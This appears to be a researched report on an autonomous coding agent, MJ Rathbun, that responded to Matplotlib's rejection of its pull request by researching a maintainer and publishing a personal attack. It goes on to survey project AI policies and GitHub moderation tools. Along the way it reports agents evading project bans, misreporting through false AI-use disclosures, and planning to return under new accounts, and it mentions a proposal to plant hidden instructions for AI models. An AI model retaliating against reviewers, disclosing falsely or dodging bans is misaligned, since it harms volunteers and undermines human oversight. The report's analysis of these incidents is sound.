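He called the post "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR closed", whether or not a written policy covered it. Matplotlib's AI rules dealt with contributions and did not mention attacks on reviewers, so the lack of a rule could otherwise have served as an excuse. He wrote that a contributor who disagreed with a decision should first leave a comment asking for an explanation. The agent's log of the dispute goes from the closed pull request to researching Shambaugh's history, with no such comment in between.

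Shambaugh wrote that personal attacks like these would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he wanted to see how this first case of its kind developed. So the agent, which had complained of discrimination, got more lenient treatment than a person would have. This probably did Matplotlib little harm, because a ban would have covered only one account on one project, and the agent had already suggested returning under another account. Leaving the account alone also let the agent apologize in the thread where it had made the accusation. But if maintainers routinely made this exception, operators would have less reason to supervise their agents.

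Shambaugh also asked AI agents not to comment on Matplotlib's AI policy. He said that the maintainers were still discussing it and knew that requiring a human in the loop had drawbacks, and that they would treat unsolicited advocacy from agents as unproductive. People can still argue for looser rules, so the request does not shut that side out of the debate. Agents can produce arguments as easily as code, and a few operators could fill the maintainers' discussion with long comments that somebody would have to read. This was a realistic concern because MJ Rathbun had already planned to collect incidents to support a case for "AI contributor rights".

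Shambaugh also made an argument specific to Matplotlib. The library exists to show data to people, and its design depends on how human vision works, which is very different from how AI models take in images. A person therefore has to judge many of the results. This is a good reason to keep people involved in decisions about colors or layout, but it barely applies to a change that replaces one NumPy function with another without changing how charts look. Shambaugh acknowledged that many maintenance tasks don't affect what users see.

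### Should maintainers judge only the code?

The agent complained that it had received "No technical review" and that Shambaugh had judged it only by its identity. "Performance is performance", Rathbun wrote, arguing that projects should welcome improvements from anyone who can deliver them. Some people who disliked the attack sympathized with this view. In *Misaligned PRs*, the WordPress developer Matt called the agent's post nasty but thought he would probably have accepted the pull request.

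The principle of judging code regardless of who wrote it is attractive because it gives unknown contributors a fair chance. Maintainers can read and test a stranger's code just as they would a colleague's, and they are less likely to miss good work if they ignore names and credentials.

Judging code on merit requires someone to review it. Suppose a project's volunteers can review ten pull requests a week and agents send 40, 30 of them good. Even if the volunteers reviewed nothing else, at least 20 good ones would go unread. A rule about who may submit lets volunteers decide before they read the code. It will turn away some useful code, but judging on merit would also leave useful code waiting, and it would take up all the reviewers' time.

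Reviewing this small pull request might have taken less time than the argument that followed, but the maintainers would have to open every submission to find the ones that are quick to review. Small changes can also be harder to judge than they look. Whether this one was worth making depended on how the speedup varied between machines, which the agent's 36% figure did not show.

The rule didn't exclude any person from contributing to Matplotlib. Under the policy as Hoffmann described it, the operator could have chosen an ordinary issue, spent some of his own time checking the agent's code, and submitted it himself.

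### Does an agent learn anything?

The maintainers' other main argument was that teaching is "wasted on ephemeral AI agents", as Shambaugh put it on The Shamblog.

On its blog, MJ Rathbun listed its lessons from the failed build and then planned to look for more good first issues "to build experience with open-source workflows". It could have used its saved notes to apply those lessons to its next pull request, so "ephemeral" is too strong.

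An agent's notes don't change its underlying model, and other agents running on the same model don't benefit from them. In this case, the operator deleted the agent's machine the following week. An agent can also get general advice about testing from a written guide, without using up a task that a maintainer prepared for a beginner. An agent that seeks out these tasks can finish them faster than volunteers can write new ones. Shambaugh had spent so long preparing this issue that the project would have lost time on it even if the agent's code had been perfect.

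Matplotlib also hopes that some newcomers will stay. Fuqua argues that contributing is a relationship, and asks who would answer questions about an agent's code or take responsibility if it caused a subtle problem three releases later. This is a serious concern for a large new feature, but it matters less for a few replaced function calls, which any maintainer could understand and undo. People also disappear after one accepted change, but a beginner might become a regular reviewer, a role that a human-in-the-loop rule closes to unsupervised agents.

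Together, the arguments about review time and teaching justify closing this pull request. They don't show that code from agents is bad, and they would be weaker if reviewing took much less effort. Shambaugh wrote in the thread that the tradeoffs would change as AI became more capable and reliable, and that the project's policies would adapt.

### Would a technical reason have been better?

To reject the code on technical grounds, Shambaugh would have had to do the review that the policy was meant to spare him, and find the technical problem in time. The reader of The Shamblog who wanted him to do this thought it would have avoided "this whole drama". But the agent had already revised its code once after a failed build and would probably have answered a technical objection with another version, whereas "this issue is for people" ends the exchange.

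A technical rejection might still have provoked a milder response. The agent built its attack on the claim of prejudice, and a comment about inconsistent benchmarks would have given that claim less support. But the agent could also have disputed the benchmarks and pointed to the speedups that Matplotlib had accepted from Shambaugh. If the real reason is a policy, a maintainer who invents a technical one to avoid trouble also misleads the contributor.

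The maintainers later decided that the speedup wasn't worth merging, so Matplotlib's users lost nothing of value when Shambaugh closed the pull request. That decision hurts the agent's case more than Shambaugh's, because the agent had asked for the code to be judged on its merits. Fuqua wrote that the code was "by all accounts, fine", which is true only in the sense that the final version passed its tests.

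### The rules before and after

Seth Larson wrote in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* (12 February 2026) that Matplotlib had a clear policy on generative AI, which the people using generative AI had not respected. How clear the policy was depends on which version was online on 10 February.

A copy of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* from 21 November 2025 has a section called "Restrictions on Generative AI Usage". The section barred contributors from posting AI output as comments. They could use AI to help write code if they fully understood the changes and could explain why the approach was correct. They also had to add something from their own "personal competency". Matplotlib reserved the right to reject low-value work that seemed AI-generated.

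An agent working alone would have had trouble meeting those conditions, but the section doesn't mention agents. The part about good first issues has no rule on AI. It begins by welcoming any contributions and recommends the labeled issues to newcomers.

Matplotlib then added a paragraph that made posting AI-generated content through bots or agents "strictly forbidden", and offenders risked a ban or a report to GitHub. Golin (2026) quoted the paragraph in an email on 23 February proposing that another project copy the policy. Hoodline's *AI Agent Attack on Matplotlib Maintainer Rattles Silicon Valley* (2026), an AI-assisted news story, had already described the rule on 17 February. Matplotlib therefore added the paragraph between 21 November and 17 February, but it is unclear whether it did so before or after the attack.

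If the paragraph was already there, Shambaugh was enforcing an explicit ban. If it was added afterwards, he was applying a general requirement for human understanding to a case the rules didn't explicitly cover. Closing the pull request would still have been reasonable, but his claim that the agent would have found the reason in the contributing guide would be less convincing. His statements at the time don't show which is true. On 12 February he wrote on The Shamblog that the project required a person who could "demonstrate understanding of the changes", which is consistent with both.

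The section was titled "Use of Generative AI" in the guide for version 3.11.0, which Matplotlib (2026) released on 11 June. Golin's email used the old title, so Matplotlib probably rewrote the section between late February and June.

| Subject | November 2025 | Guide for version 3.11.0 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | No mention | May not open issues or pull requests, or comment |
| Code written with AI | Allowed if the contributor understands and can explain it | The contributor must also be able to solve the problem without AI |
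| Comments written with AI | Not allowed | AI may translate or proofread, keeping close to the person's own wording |
| Good first issues | Recommended for newcomers | Maintainers close AI-generated pull requests |
| Disclosure | A link to the policy for people who used AI | A separate section for stating whether and how they used it |
| Penalties | Rejection | Rejection, a ban or a report to GitHub |

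The new title sounds friendlier, and the section begins by acknowledging that AI tools can be helpful, but most of the rules are stricter. The main exception is the rule on comments, which now accommodates people who need help with their English.

The rule on good first issues now matches the reason Shambaugh gave in February. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* explains that these issues are for newcomers with "a genuine interest in improving Matplotlib", in the hope that they will keep taking part. The rule covers all AI-generated pull requests, so it applies equally to an agent and to a person who has a chatbot do the whole task. This fits the teaching purpose, since neither gets the practice. The guide also now instructs first-time contributors to finish one pull request before opening another, which limits how much reviewing a new account can create.

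Other parts will be hard to enforce. Contributors aren't allowed to use AI to solve problems they couldn't solve themselves, but a reviewer can't reliably tell what someone could have done alone. The disclosure section depends on contributors being honest, and curl's experience with a similar form was discouraging.

The ban on agents is both too broad and too narrow if read literally. It covers a developer who checks every line and then has a coding agent open the pull request, even though a person has done the work the policy is meant to ensure. Maintainers will probably use some judgment in such cases, if they notice them. The ban doesn't cover an operator who pastes in an agent's output by hand, although the separate rule about understanding the code does. Fuqua points out that the maintainers caught MJ Rathbun because its website identified it as an agent, and he expects most later agents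 not to identify themselves. A ban gives operators another reason to hide that they are using agents.

The new rules may have been a response to the attack. They ban agents from commenting, and the wording on penalties now covers people who harm "the project or its community" through irresponsible use of AI. But Shambaugh wrote that agents were already appearing in the weeks before the attack, so Matplotlib had a reason to tighten its rules anyway. The guide does not mention the incident, and it is unclear whether the developers discussed it when they changed the text. It is also unclear whether NumFOCUS, the nonprofit that sponsors Matplotlib, took a public position.

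MJ Rathbun's pull request and its comment linking to the attack would both clearly violate the June rules. So would its apology in the thread, since agents may not comment at all. The attack post was on the agent's own website, so Matplotlib's maintainers could not remove it. They could only ban the account or report it to GitHub.

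## How did other projects change their rules and moderation?

Many open-source projects adopted rules on AI contributions in 2026. Most allow code written with AI as long as a person understands it and takes responsibility for it. Maintainers usually introduced these rules because poor submissions took up too much of their time or because they worried about copyright. Few cited the attack on Shambaugh, and only one project, Amsterdam, is known to have responded to it with a rule against public pressure on maintainers.

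### How common are AI policies?

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched 2,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245 of them, about one in eight. They added policies from 36 other well-known projects and organizations and classified all 281 by hand. About 83% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions, and 15% forbade it.

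Projects that allowed AI use usually set conditions. Two-thirds of the policies required a lot of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and explaining the change, and almost half required contributors to disclose that they had used AI. Projects were stricter about discussion, with 28% of the policies banning AI-written comments and 14% allowing them. A maintainer may therefore accept a patch written with AI help but reject AI-written comments about it.

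Hora and colleagues counted 26 rules against autonomous agents, so at most about 9% of the policies had one. Many more projects would probably reject an agent like MJ Rathbun, because an unsupervised agent can't meet a requirement for human review.

In a wider search of 10,000 popular repositories, the researchers found 92 files devoted to AI policy, 84 of them created in 2026. The attack may have prompted some of these, but agents were also submitting more code over the same period. The researchers found 31 commit messages (short notes attached to a change) that clearly explained why a maintainer had changed one of these files. Several mention slop or disclosure, and none mentions an attack on a maintainer, but the messages are only a line long and may leave out part of the reason.

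Projects in general show little sign of becoming more hostile to AI. An earlier study by the same group found that 78% of 118 policies were permissive, a slightly smaller share than in the new sample, though the two samples aren't directly comparable. Developers of the Linux distribution Debian voted in August 2026 on whether to ban the use of language models. According to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, the winning option only encourages contributors to disclose AI assistance.

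### Six kinds of response

Some projects ban AI-generated work entirely. One is felix86, which runs software built for ordinary PC processors on RISC-V chips. Its *Generative AI* policy states, "Code generated wholly or in part by GenAI will not be merged." The ban also covers artwork, engineering decisions and technical discussions. Anyone who breaks it in the project's repositories or chat gets a warning, then a ban. The developers' reasons include copyright, the value they place on human creativity, and the effect of AI on the price of computer parts. The phone operating system postmarketOS had a document explaining why generative AI was a bad idea, but it did not prohibit its use. LWN's *postmarketOS FOSDEM 2026 and hackathon recap* (2026) reports that the project decided to add a prohibition.

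Copyright is a common reason for a full ban. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 67 projects with rules on AI and classed 14 as mainly prohibitionist. One of them is the emulator QEMU, whose maintainers decline AI-generated code because they consider its copyright status unsettled. Such a project has no reason to relax its ban when models write better code, but better code could reduce the effort of reviewing it, which was Matplotlib's main argument.

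Other projects allow AI tools but don't let agents submit work on their own. NumPy's *AI Policy* rules out any agent that "writes code and then submits a pull request autonomously". A person has to check the code and submit it. The developers also ask contributors not to let AI speak for them, except for translation and grammar.

NumPy took most of this text from SciPy, a library of scientific algorithms built on NumPy, and other projects have since copied NumPy. *Policy on generative AI*, from silx, a Python toolkit for X-ray data, follows NumPy's rules and treats fully autonomous submission as a breach of the duty to disclose AI use. In March, Cock (2026) told fellow developers of Biopython, a biology library, that he expected NumPy's policy to become a model for Python projects (*Biopython and AI PRs*).

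Some maintainers name OpenClaw in their rules. Hora and colleagues quote bans on it from starship, which customizes the command line, and from requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, address agents directly, telling any fully autonomous agent to stop and to update its memory to remove llama.cpp from its list of projects to contribute to. OpenClaw was still new when the attack happened, so rules that mention it date from about then or later. Hora and colleagues don't report whether the attack prompted any of these rules.

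Projects that hold a person responsible for AI-assisted changes often require contributors to disclose their use of AI and understand what they submit. The search engine SearXNG's *AI Policy* requires both and adds that "AI should never be the main author of the PR." Contributors therefore have to write most of the change themselves, a much stricter requirement than understanding it. SearXNG's developers reused some of Matplotlib's wording, including the complaint that AI comments "tend to be formulaic and low content", and some from Ghostty, a terminal program.

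Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* is less strict about who writes the code. Outside contributors must name the tool they used, say how much of the work it did, and "fully understand all code." The policy exempts maintainers because they have already shown good judgment. People who submit slop go on a public "denouncement list" that other projects can consult.

A few projects reserve beginners' tasks for people. The *AI policy* of UltraPlot, a plotting library based on Matplotlib, includes the rule "Good first issues must be written by humans". silx bans all AI use on issues marked as easy. The *Generative AI Contributions Policy* of The Carpentries, which teaches researchers coding and data skills, also rejects AI-generated comments and solutions on good first issues. Both projects give much the same reason as Shambaugh did, that these issues are meant to give people practice.

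Python's developers made the quality of the work the main test. Under their *Guidelines for using AI tools*, maintainers may close unproductive issues and pull requests "regardless of whether AI tools were used or not", and may block people who keep opening them. The machine-learning library scikit-learn has an *Automated Contributions Policy* that is about automation more than AI. Its maintainers ask people not to submit anything from "fully-automated tools" and may close such work at their sole discretion. With this kind of rule, reviewers don't have to prove that a model wrote something, but they still have to look at the work.

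Some projects have stopped taking pull requests from outsiders. The maintainers of PocketBase, a database program, wrote that "Due to recent LLM spam" only existing collaborators could open them. Anyone else with a fix can open an issue or discussion and link to their own copy of the code. Yang and colleagues report that the drawing tool tldraw also closed external pull requests, as a temporary measure until GitHub offered better controls. Hora and colleagues found only three such policies, but Bleasel (2026) wrote in *The value of open source* at the end of October that a growing list of maintainers had stopped accepting pull requests altogether.

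| Response | Examples | Would it have ruled out MJ Rathbun's pull request? | How an operator could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | felix86, QEMU | Yes | Hide the use of AI |
| No autonomous submissions | NumPy, silx | Yes | Submit the agent's work by hand |
| A responsible person who discloses AI use | SearXNG, Ghostty | Yes, because nobody had checked the code | Claim to have checked it |
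| Newcomer tasks reserved for people | UltraPlot, The Carpentries | Yes, because of the issue's label | Choose another issue |
| Rules on low-quality work | Python | Perhaps not, since the final version passed its tests | Submit better work |
| No outside pull requests | PocketBase | Yes, before anyone had to reject it | Open an issue instead |

### Which rules came from the Matplotlib case?

Several of these policies predate the attack, so they can't be reactions to it. Ghostty tightened its rules on 22 January 2026. mitchellh (*Updated AI usage policy for contributions*, 2026) explained that bad submissions had increased tenfold or more because writing them no longer took any effort. He called the new policy "an anti-idiot stance", not an anti-AI one, and offered to keep helping junior developers who put the AI aside. A week later, Rouault (*Call for vote on QEP 408 "AI tool use policy"*,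 2026) proposed rules for the mapping program QGIS because people had begun sending it AI-written pull requests.

Amsterdam is the clearest case of a project directly influenced by the incident. Its developer described a change to the code of conduct as "more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans." The old text allowed AI-generated work if the contributor could explain it and took responsibility for it. The new text lets only "identifiable human participants" submit contributions and bars agents from opening issues or pull requests on their own. Maintainers can also reject work for any reason consistent with the project's goals.

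The new text also prohibits harassment, "public pressure campaigns" and attempts to coerce decisions through social media or other outside channels. This would cover an attack post on an agent's own website, so a maintainer in Shambaugh's position could cite the code of conduct.

Under the rule, a contributor who writes a fair but critical blog post about a rejection might be accused of running a pressure campaign. It's also unclear whether "identifiable" excludes people who contribute under a pseudonym, as some do to avoid harassment. Banning an agent for breaking the code also doesn't take its post offline.

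The developers of Apache NuttX, an operating system for small devices, considered copying Matplotlib's policy. The discussion began when Matteo Golin suggested hiding instructions for AI models in the contributing guide and in the issue and pull request forms. A model that read them would add telltale text to its output, so maintainers could spot people who had pasted in the output without reading it. The Matplotlib attack was one of several reasons for his suggestion. He began by saying that NuttX had received AI-generated pull requests too. He also cited the disputed Matplotlib pull request, Matplotlib's policy, a story about slop at the game engine Godot, and a report of an agent that had been sending maintainers unsolicited messages.

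On 23 February Golin called a vote on adopting Matplotlib's rules almost word for word, including the ban on posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. Jehudi (2026) thought the ban was too strict. He argued that someone might write the code themselves and use AI to describe it for reviewers, especially if English wasn't their first language. He saw having an agent submit the pull request as "a next natural step". He proposed instead to warn that automated posts could be of low value and to let maintainers ban people for them, without forbidding automation.

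Golin agreed that help with English was reasonable and thought the policy already allowed it. He would not accept automatic submission, because no person would be involved. Another developer, Sebastien Lorquet, supported the strong wording because he thought people treat vague advice as optional. Jehudi's point about language was reasonable, and Matplotlib has since changed its rules to allow translation and proofreading. But a contributor who has written the code and checked the description can easily submit them too, so banning automatic submission adds very little work.

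Tomek Cedro offered a much stricter draft. It allowed AI for brainstorming, research and checking text, but banned AI-generated code and messages, even if lightly edited. Contributors could be banned for a first violation. Cedro suggested that such code broke the Apache Software Foundation's rules, but marked the claim as needing a citation. Golin later shared a list of AI policies in which all the Apache projects were less restrictive than Cedro's draft.

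On 3 March Golin wrote that the vote had "somewhat turned into a discussion". He had also asked Tim Hoffmann for permission to use Matplotlib's text. Hoffmann had told him to take whatever seemed useful and said that Matplotlib would keep revising it. No result of the vote seems to be public. NuttX's *Contributing Guide* for version 13.0.0 still had no section on AI in July, so the proposal had probably stalled. The guide does require contributors to provide test logs from at least one real device. An agent without access to the hardware couldn't produce genuine logs, but a model can invent them, as curl's experience with a fake debugging session shows.

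### SciPy's argument about newcomers

*Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy* cited the large and growing number of AI-generated pull requests SciPy was receiving, and argued that it would help to have written rules to point to. In an earlier thread, *A policy on generative AI assisted contributions*, one developer had opposed all generative AI on legal and moral grounds. SciPy decided to allow it under conditions, and its *AI Policy* bars agents from submitting pull requests autonomously.

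A few months later, Jake reported in *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI* that newcomers were still giving an issue to a coding agent and immediately opening a pull request. He wrote that replying to them was pointless because he was just prompting the model indirectly. He thought it was also bad for maintainers' morale. He proposed that first-time contributors be required to write their own code, since people become useful contributors by working out how to solve problems.

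One participant pointed to a softer rule at mypy, a tool that checks Python code for errors. Its maintainers discourage newcomers from using language models and close their pull requests if a model wrote most of the code. The participant supported a similar rule but worried that a complete ban would stop newcomers from using AI to learn the codebase.

Another developer objected to singling out newcomers. He cared whether people had put in some effort, and he didn't want unsupervised AI work from experienced contributors either. His own first contribution fixed two typos and took a whole afternoon, because he had to learn how to use GitHub and build the documentation. He suggested that somebody who fixes 57 typos across 32 documents has probably used an automatic tool. In a further reply, a participant questioned whether effort was the right measure, since a task that is hard for one person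 is easy for another. The participant wrote that maintainers really decide on quality, but that assessing it takes experience.

The best objection to Jake's proposal concerned people who contribute once and don't intend to stay, such as those who package SciPy for Linux distributions or maintain libraries that depend on it. They find a real problem, fix it and move on, and SciPy values their work. If they had already used AI to find the bug, Jake's rule might make them redo the work before SciPy would accept it.

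A rule that covers only beginners' issues, like silx's, would avoid most of this conflict, because a packager with a real bug to fix doesn't need a practice task. But it would do less to reduce the number of poor pull requests, since people who want their name in the project's history can choose other issues.

The thread's participants didn't settle on a new rule. Jake intended to enforce his rule through contributors' own declarations, which he admitted was imperfect. Another participant doubted that any such measure would help, because people who read and follow the guidelines had never been the problem.

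### Do agents follow the rules?

Yang, He and Zhou tested how agents respond to such rules in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026). They gave four coding agents real issues from 49 projects, with copies of each project's code and contribution rules. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In 347 runs, the agent had to find the relevant policy for itself, and it opened the policy file in 12 of them (3.5%).

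Each agent worked on about 30 issues from projects that banned AI contributions, and no agent declined an issue because of the ban. The researchers then put the ban into a file that the agents load automatically. GPT-5.5 declined in three of 30 runs, and the other agents never did. In a separate test, the researchers waited until each agent had finished, told it that it had broken the ban, and asked it to withdraw its work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in seven of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

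Rules that add a step worked better. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always added a required disclosure after one reminder that they had left it out. But some disclosures were false. Agents running on GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes credited the work to Claude, and in some runs an agent ticked a box stating that no AI had been used. A project could therefore receive a false declaration even if the agent's operator never meant to deceive anyone.

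Unlike MJ Rathbun, these agents had been told to fix a particular issue, so following the ban meant failing at the task. MJ Rathbun looked for projects itself and could have moved on to another one. An instruction like the one from llama.cpp might work better on an agent that finds its own projects, particularly if the agent saved the instruction in its memory, but nobody seems to have tested this. Newer models may also behave differently.

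Yang and colleagues conclude that projects have to enforce bans from outside the agent, for example by requiring human review or using a bot to close AI-written pull requests. A bot can only do this if it can detect that AI wrote the code, and operators can hide that. A participant in the NixOS Linux project's discussion *Call to ban AI commits* said that bans are unenforceable. Bans also mostly affect honest people, who give up a useful tool while others keep using it secretly.

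A rule can be useful even if agents ignore it. Rouault admitted that a policy would not stop AI-written pull requests at QGIS, but said it would give maintainers a rule to cite. They would no longer have to explain each rejection from scratch or argue about whether the rule should exist. That saves time, which is the main reason most projects adopted these policies.

### Closing, blocking and sharing the work

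Closing the pull request is the most common penalty. Hora and colleagues found it in 91 policies, often with little or no review, and found threats to ban or block people in 39. One participant in the SciPy thread recommended closing low-effort work without further discussion. This saves maintainers time and gives an agent no detailed reply to quote and dispute, but it is harder on people who made an honest attempt.

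The maintainers of vitest, a tool for testing web code, label a submission "maybe automated" if it seems to involve no human. It then closes automatically after three days unless a real person responds. A contributor who was mislabeled can correct the mistake with a short reply. An agent could also write that reply, but the maintainers will have spent very little time on the submission by then.

Participants in the SciPy thread proposed other ways to reduce the burden. One maintainer suggested a bot to close pull requests that lack an AI disclosure. He also proposed taking turns sorting through poor submissions, because Jake seemed to be doing most of it and it was taking a toll. Another maintainer wanted people to explain how they found a problem and why it mattered, so that the team could set aside problems found by pointing a language model at the code.

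The bot and the rota could also make individual maintainers less exposed to attacks, although nobody in the thread proposed them for that reason. If a shared account had closed MJ Rathbun's pull request with a standard message and a link to the policy, the agent would have had no obvious person to research. A rota would protect maintainers less, because each rejection would still carry somebody's name, but the same volunteer would be less likely to be the target every time.

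None of the policies described here includes an instruction to reject work in the project's name. Doing so would deprive newcomers of the benefit of knowing who has read their work, and maintainers at EuroPython were already complaining about the loss of human contact. A project could use a shared account only for suspected agents and let people sign their replies to everyone else. Even then, anyone could look up on GitHub who wrote a policy, and a determined agent could attack that person instead.

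Foundations have begun to help with AI policy. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports NuttX and many other projects, created the post of Vice President, Responsible AI, to coordinate policies and good practice, and set up a Responsible AI Committee to give projects access to models and tools. This could save small teams from writing their own rules, and better tools might reduce review time. A volunteer under attack would need different help, such as a public statement from the foundation, legal advice, or somebody else to answer reporters and moderate the thread. A foundation is well placed to provide this because it has staff and can speak in its own name.

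### Does any of this protect against smears?

Most of these rules were not meant to protect reviewers from public attacks. *To Ban or not to Ban?*, by Yang and colleagues, identifies seven kinds of concern, including fake security reports, copyright and the burden of review, but not retaliation against maintainers. It covers policies as they stood in February 2026, so it would have missed most reactions to the Matplotlib case. But none of the ten countermeasures in the September study by Hora and colleagues addresses retaliation either.

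A clear rule makes a rejection less personal, because a maintainer who links to a policy the whole team agreed on is obviously not acting on a private grudge. This probably matters more to people who read an attack afterwards than to the agent that writes it. A more explicit rule might not have stopped MJ Rathbun from alleging prejudice, but it would have made the accusation easier to refute, because anyone could have quickly checked the rule.

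A ban can also give an agent something to attack because it rejects code without evaluating it, which was MJ Rathbun's complaint. Ghostty's policy would be even easier to attack, since its maintainers openly use AI and exempt themselves from the restrictions. They have a good reason, because they have earned one another's trust, but MJ Rathbun alleged hypocrisy on much weaker grounds. Rules based on quality are harder to portray as discrimination, but maintainers have to do some reviewing to apply them, and an agent can still dispute their technical judgment.

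Ghostty's denouncement list could make things worse. It is a public record meant to damage the reputations of people who submit slop, so it resembles an attack post, although its accusations are narrower and based on what the person did. An agent's operator can open a new account and lose nothing, but a person listed by mistake may also be shut out of other projects and has a real grievance to publish.

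Barring outsiders from opening pull requests would have prevented the dispute with MJ Rathbun most reliably, because Shambaugh would have had no pull request to reject. But Matplotlib would also have lost the newcomers its good first issues were meant to attract, and an agent could still have opened an issue that someone would have had to reject.

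## What can code-hosting platforms and makers of agents do?

GitHub hosted the pull request, the agent's account and the attack post, so it had more power over this attack than anyone except the operator. Its rules cover such attacks, but they only help once a post is up, and most of the tools it released in 2026 control how much code strangers can submit. Stopping an agent from writing or publishing an attack is mostly up to the people who make its software and its model.

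### GitHub's rules on bots and harassment

Only humans may create GitHub accounts, but a person may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks. Under the terms that took effect on 27 April 2026, GitHub holds that person responsible for what the account does, even if other people also direct it. Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal account. GitHub requires a valid email address but not a real name, so an operator can follow the rules and remain anonymous.

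MJ Rathbun's account would probably be allowed under these terms if the operator created it himself. If the agent created it, the account broke the ban on accounts registered by bots. The operator said only that the agent had its own accounts, so outsiders can't tell who created this one.

The attack post is easier to judge. GitHub bans "targeted personal attacks", though it says criticism of public figures, projects or matters of public interest isn't necessarily harassment. A post arguing that Matplotlib should accept code from agents would probably be allowed, and should be. But MJ Rathbun's post named a volunteer, called him insecure and attributed a made-up thought to him, and the agent described the post as a counterattack in its own log.

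GitHub warns that sharing even public information to harass someone may break its harassment rule, so the agent may have broken it even though everything it found out about Shambaugh was already public. Intent is usually hard to prove, but this agent left some evidence of it by filing its searches under "Research the target".

GitHub also bans defamatory content. Defamation would be a harder basis for a complaint than a personal attack, because staff would have to decide which claims were false and which were only opinion. Shambaugh later said the post wasn't libelous.

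GitHub's staff consider each report in context. The steps GitHub says they may take include removing or disabling content, making it less visible, and hiding or suspending an account. The account's owner can appeal. Maintainers can delete comments, lock threads and block users without waiting for GitHub, but only in their own projects. Matplotlib's maintainers could have deleted the agent's comment linking to the attack, but not the post itself.

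GitHub doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the case, and it is still unclear whether the company had anything to do with the post's disappearance. GitHub had not deleted the agent's account by 21 February, when the profile showed the agent's farewell.

### Taking a post down or keeping the evidence

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh says he asked GitHub not to delete the account so that there would be a public record. The record was useful because it included the agent's log of the dispute and data on when the agent was active.

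Deletion also makes the wider problem harder to study. During Vanderose's work on the study of slop, seven pull requests disappeared between data collection and classification. More may have disappeared before collection began.

But when an accusation is kept as a public record, people can still find it. Shambaugh could accept this because his own account of the dispute soon became better known than the agent's. A maintainer with no audience would probably want the page taken down before an employer found it.

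GitHub could disable the web page that carries an accusation without deleting the repository that holds the page's files. Somebody searching for the target's name would then be less likely to find the accusation, but an investigator could still read it. GitHub could also give the target a copy of the evidence before removing it. Neither step would get rid of every copy, because anyone can copy a public repository while it is up.

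GitHub faced a similar choice over abusive pull requests. In February it said maintainers would soon be able to delete them, but it later decided to let maintainers archive them instead, because some organizations have to keep records for legal reasons and many maintainers want the context. According to GitHub's *Repository admins can archive pull requests* (2026), archiving closes and locks the thread and shows an error page to everyone except the project's administrators.

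Archiving MJ Rathbun's pull request would have been a mistake, because it would have hidden Hoffmann's explanation, Shambaugh's reply and the agent's apology along with the accusation. Anyone who came across the attack post could not have checked it against the original discussion. Deleting only the comment that linked to the post would have kept the useful parts of the thread.

### GitHub's new settings

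Ashley Wolf, who directs GitHub's open-source programs, described the company's plans in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* on 12 February, the day after the attack. The title refers to Usenet, an early discussion network where new university students arrived each September and gradually learned the customs, until commercial internet providers began bringing in newcomers all year round. Wolf wrote about the volume of contributions and did not mention the attack. GitHub had presumably planned the first settings before it happened.

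| Released in 2026 | What a project can do | Effect on MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Turn off pull requests, or let only collaborators open them | Would have blocked its pull request |
| 17 June | Cap the pull requests each outsider can have open | Probably none, since one was enough to start the dispute |
| By 30 June | Let only collaborators open issues | None, since Shambaugh wrote the issue |
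| 16 July | Archive pull requests | Could have hidden the thread afterwards |
| 12 November | Appoint moderators who have no access to the code | Could have shared the work of moderating the issue |

None of these settings affects what an agent publishes on its own website. Only the February setting would have blocked MJ Rathbun's code, along with code from everyone else who wasn't already a collaborator. According to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), turning pull requests off also hides existing ones, so the public would lose access to years of technical discussion on a project like Matplotlib. Restricting pull requests to collaborators avoids this.

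An agent that can't open a pull request may open an issue instead. The June setting prevents this by letting only collaborators create issues. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports that the setting also stops outsiders from creating issues through comments, discussions or GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot. But a project that uses the setting will no longer get bug reports from ordinary users through its issue tracker.

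The cap on pull requests does less damage. Outsiders who reach it have to close a pull request, or wait for a maintainer to merge one, before they can open another. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) notes that drafts don't count toward the cap and that maintainers can exempt people they trust. In 30 answers (17.5%) to a survey about AI-written pull requests, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers had already asked for controls on volume, such as a cap or a rule that contributors discuss an idea first.

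Nicholas Tindle, who maintains the agent software AutoGPT, says in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that the limit has made his team want to review pull requests again. OpenClaw's maintainers had been getting so many pull requests that they built bots to fight the spam.

A cap in one project does little to limit an agent like MJ Rathbun, which was submitting code to many projects. Wolf acknowledges this gap, and in June GitHub was exploring limits that would apply across projects. Such limits might have slowed MJ Rathbun down, and could have stopped it before it reached Matplotlib if it had already submitted enough code elsewhere.

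GitHub has also considered requiring each pull request to link to an existing issue. MJ Rathbun's pull request addressed one, so the requirement would have made no difference.

GitHub also plans to let contributors exceed the cap automatically if their account is old enough or the project has already merged their work. According to Longterm Wiki's date, the agent's account was ten days old when it opened the pull request. A strict 30-day minimum would have kept it out, but GitHub's plan uses account age only to relax the cap, so the agent's first pull request would still have gone through. A strict minimum would also block a student who joins GitHub to try a good first issue, and a patient operator could get around it by waiting.

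### Vetting contributors

Some maintainers want to know who a contributor is before they review any code. Mitchell Hashimoto built a tool for this called Vouch and uses it for Ghostty. A project keeps a public text file of approved usernames. When someone opens a pull request, Vouch looks for their name in the file and can close the request automatically if it isn't there. A maintainer adds a newcomer by writing "vouch" in a reply to them.

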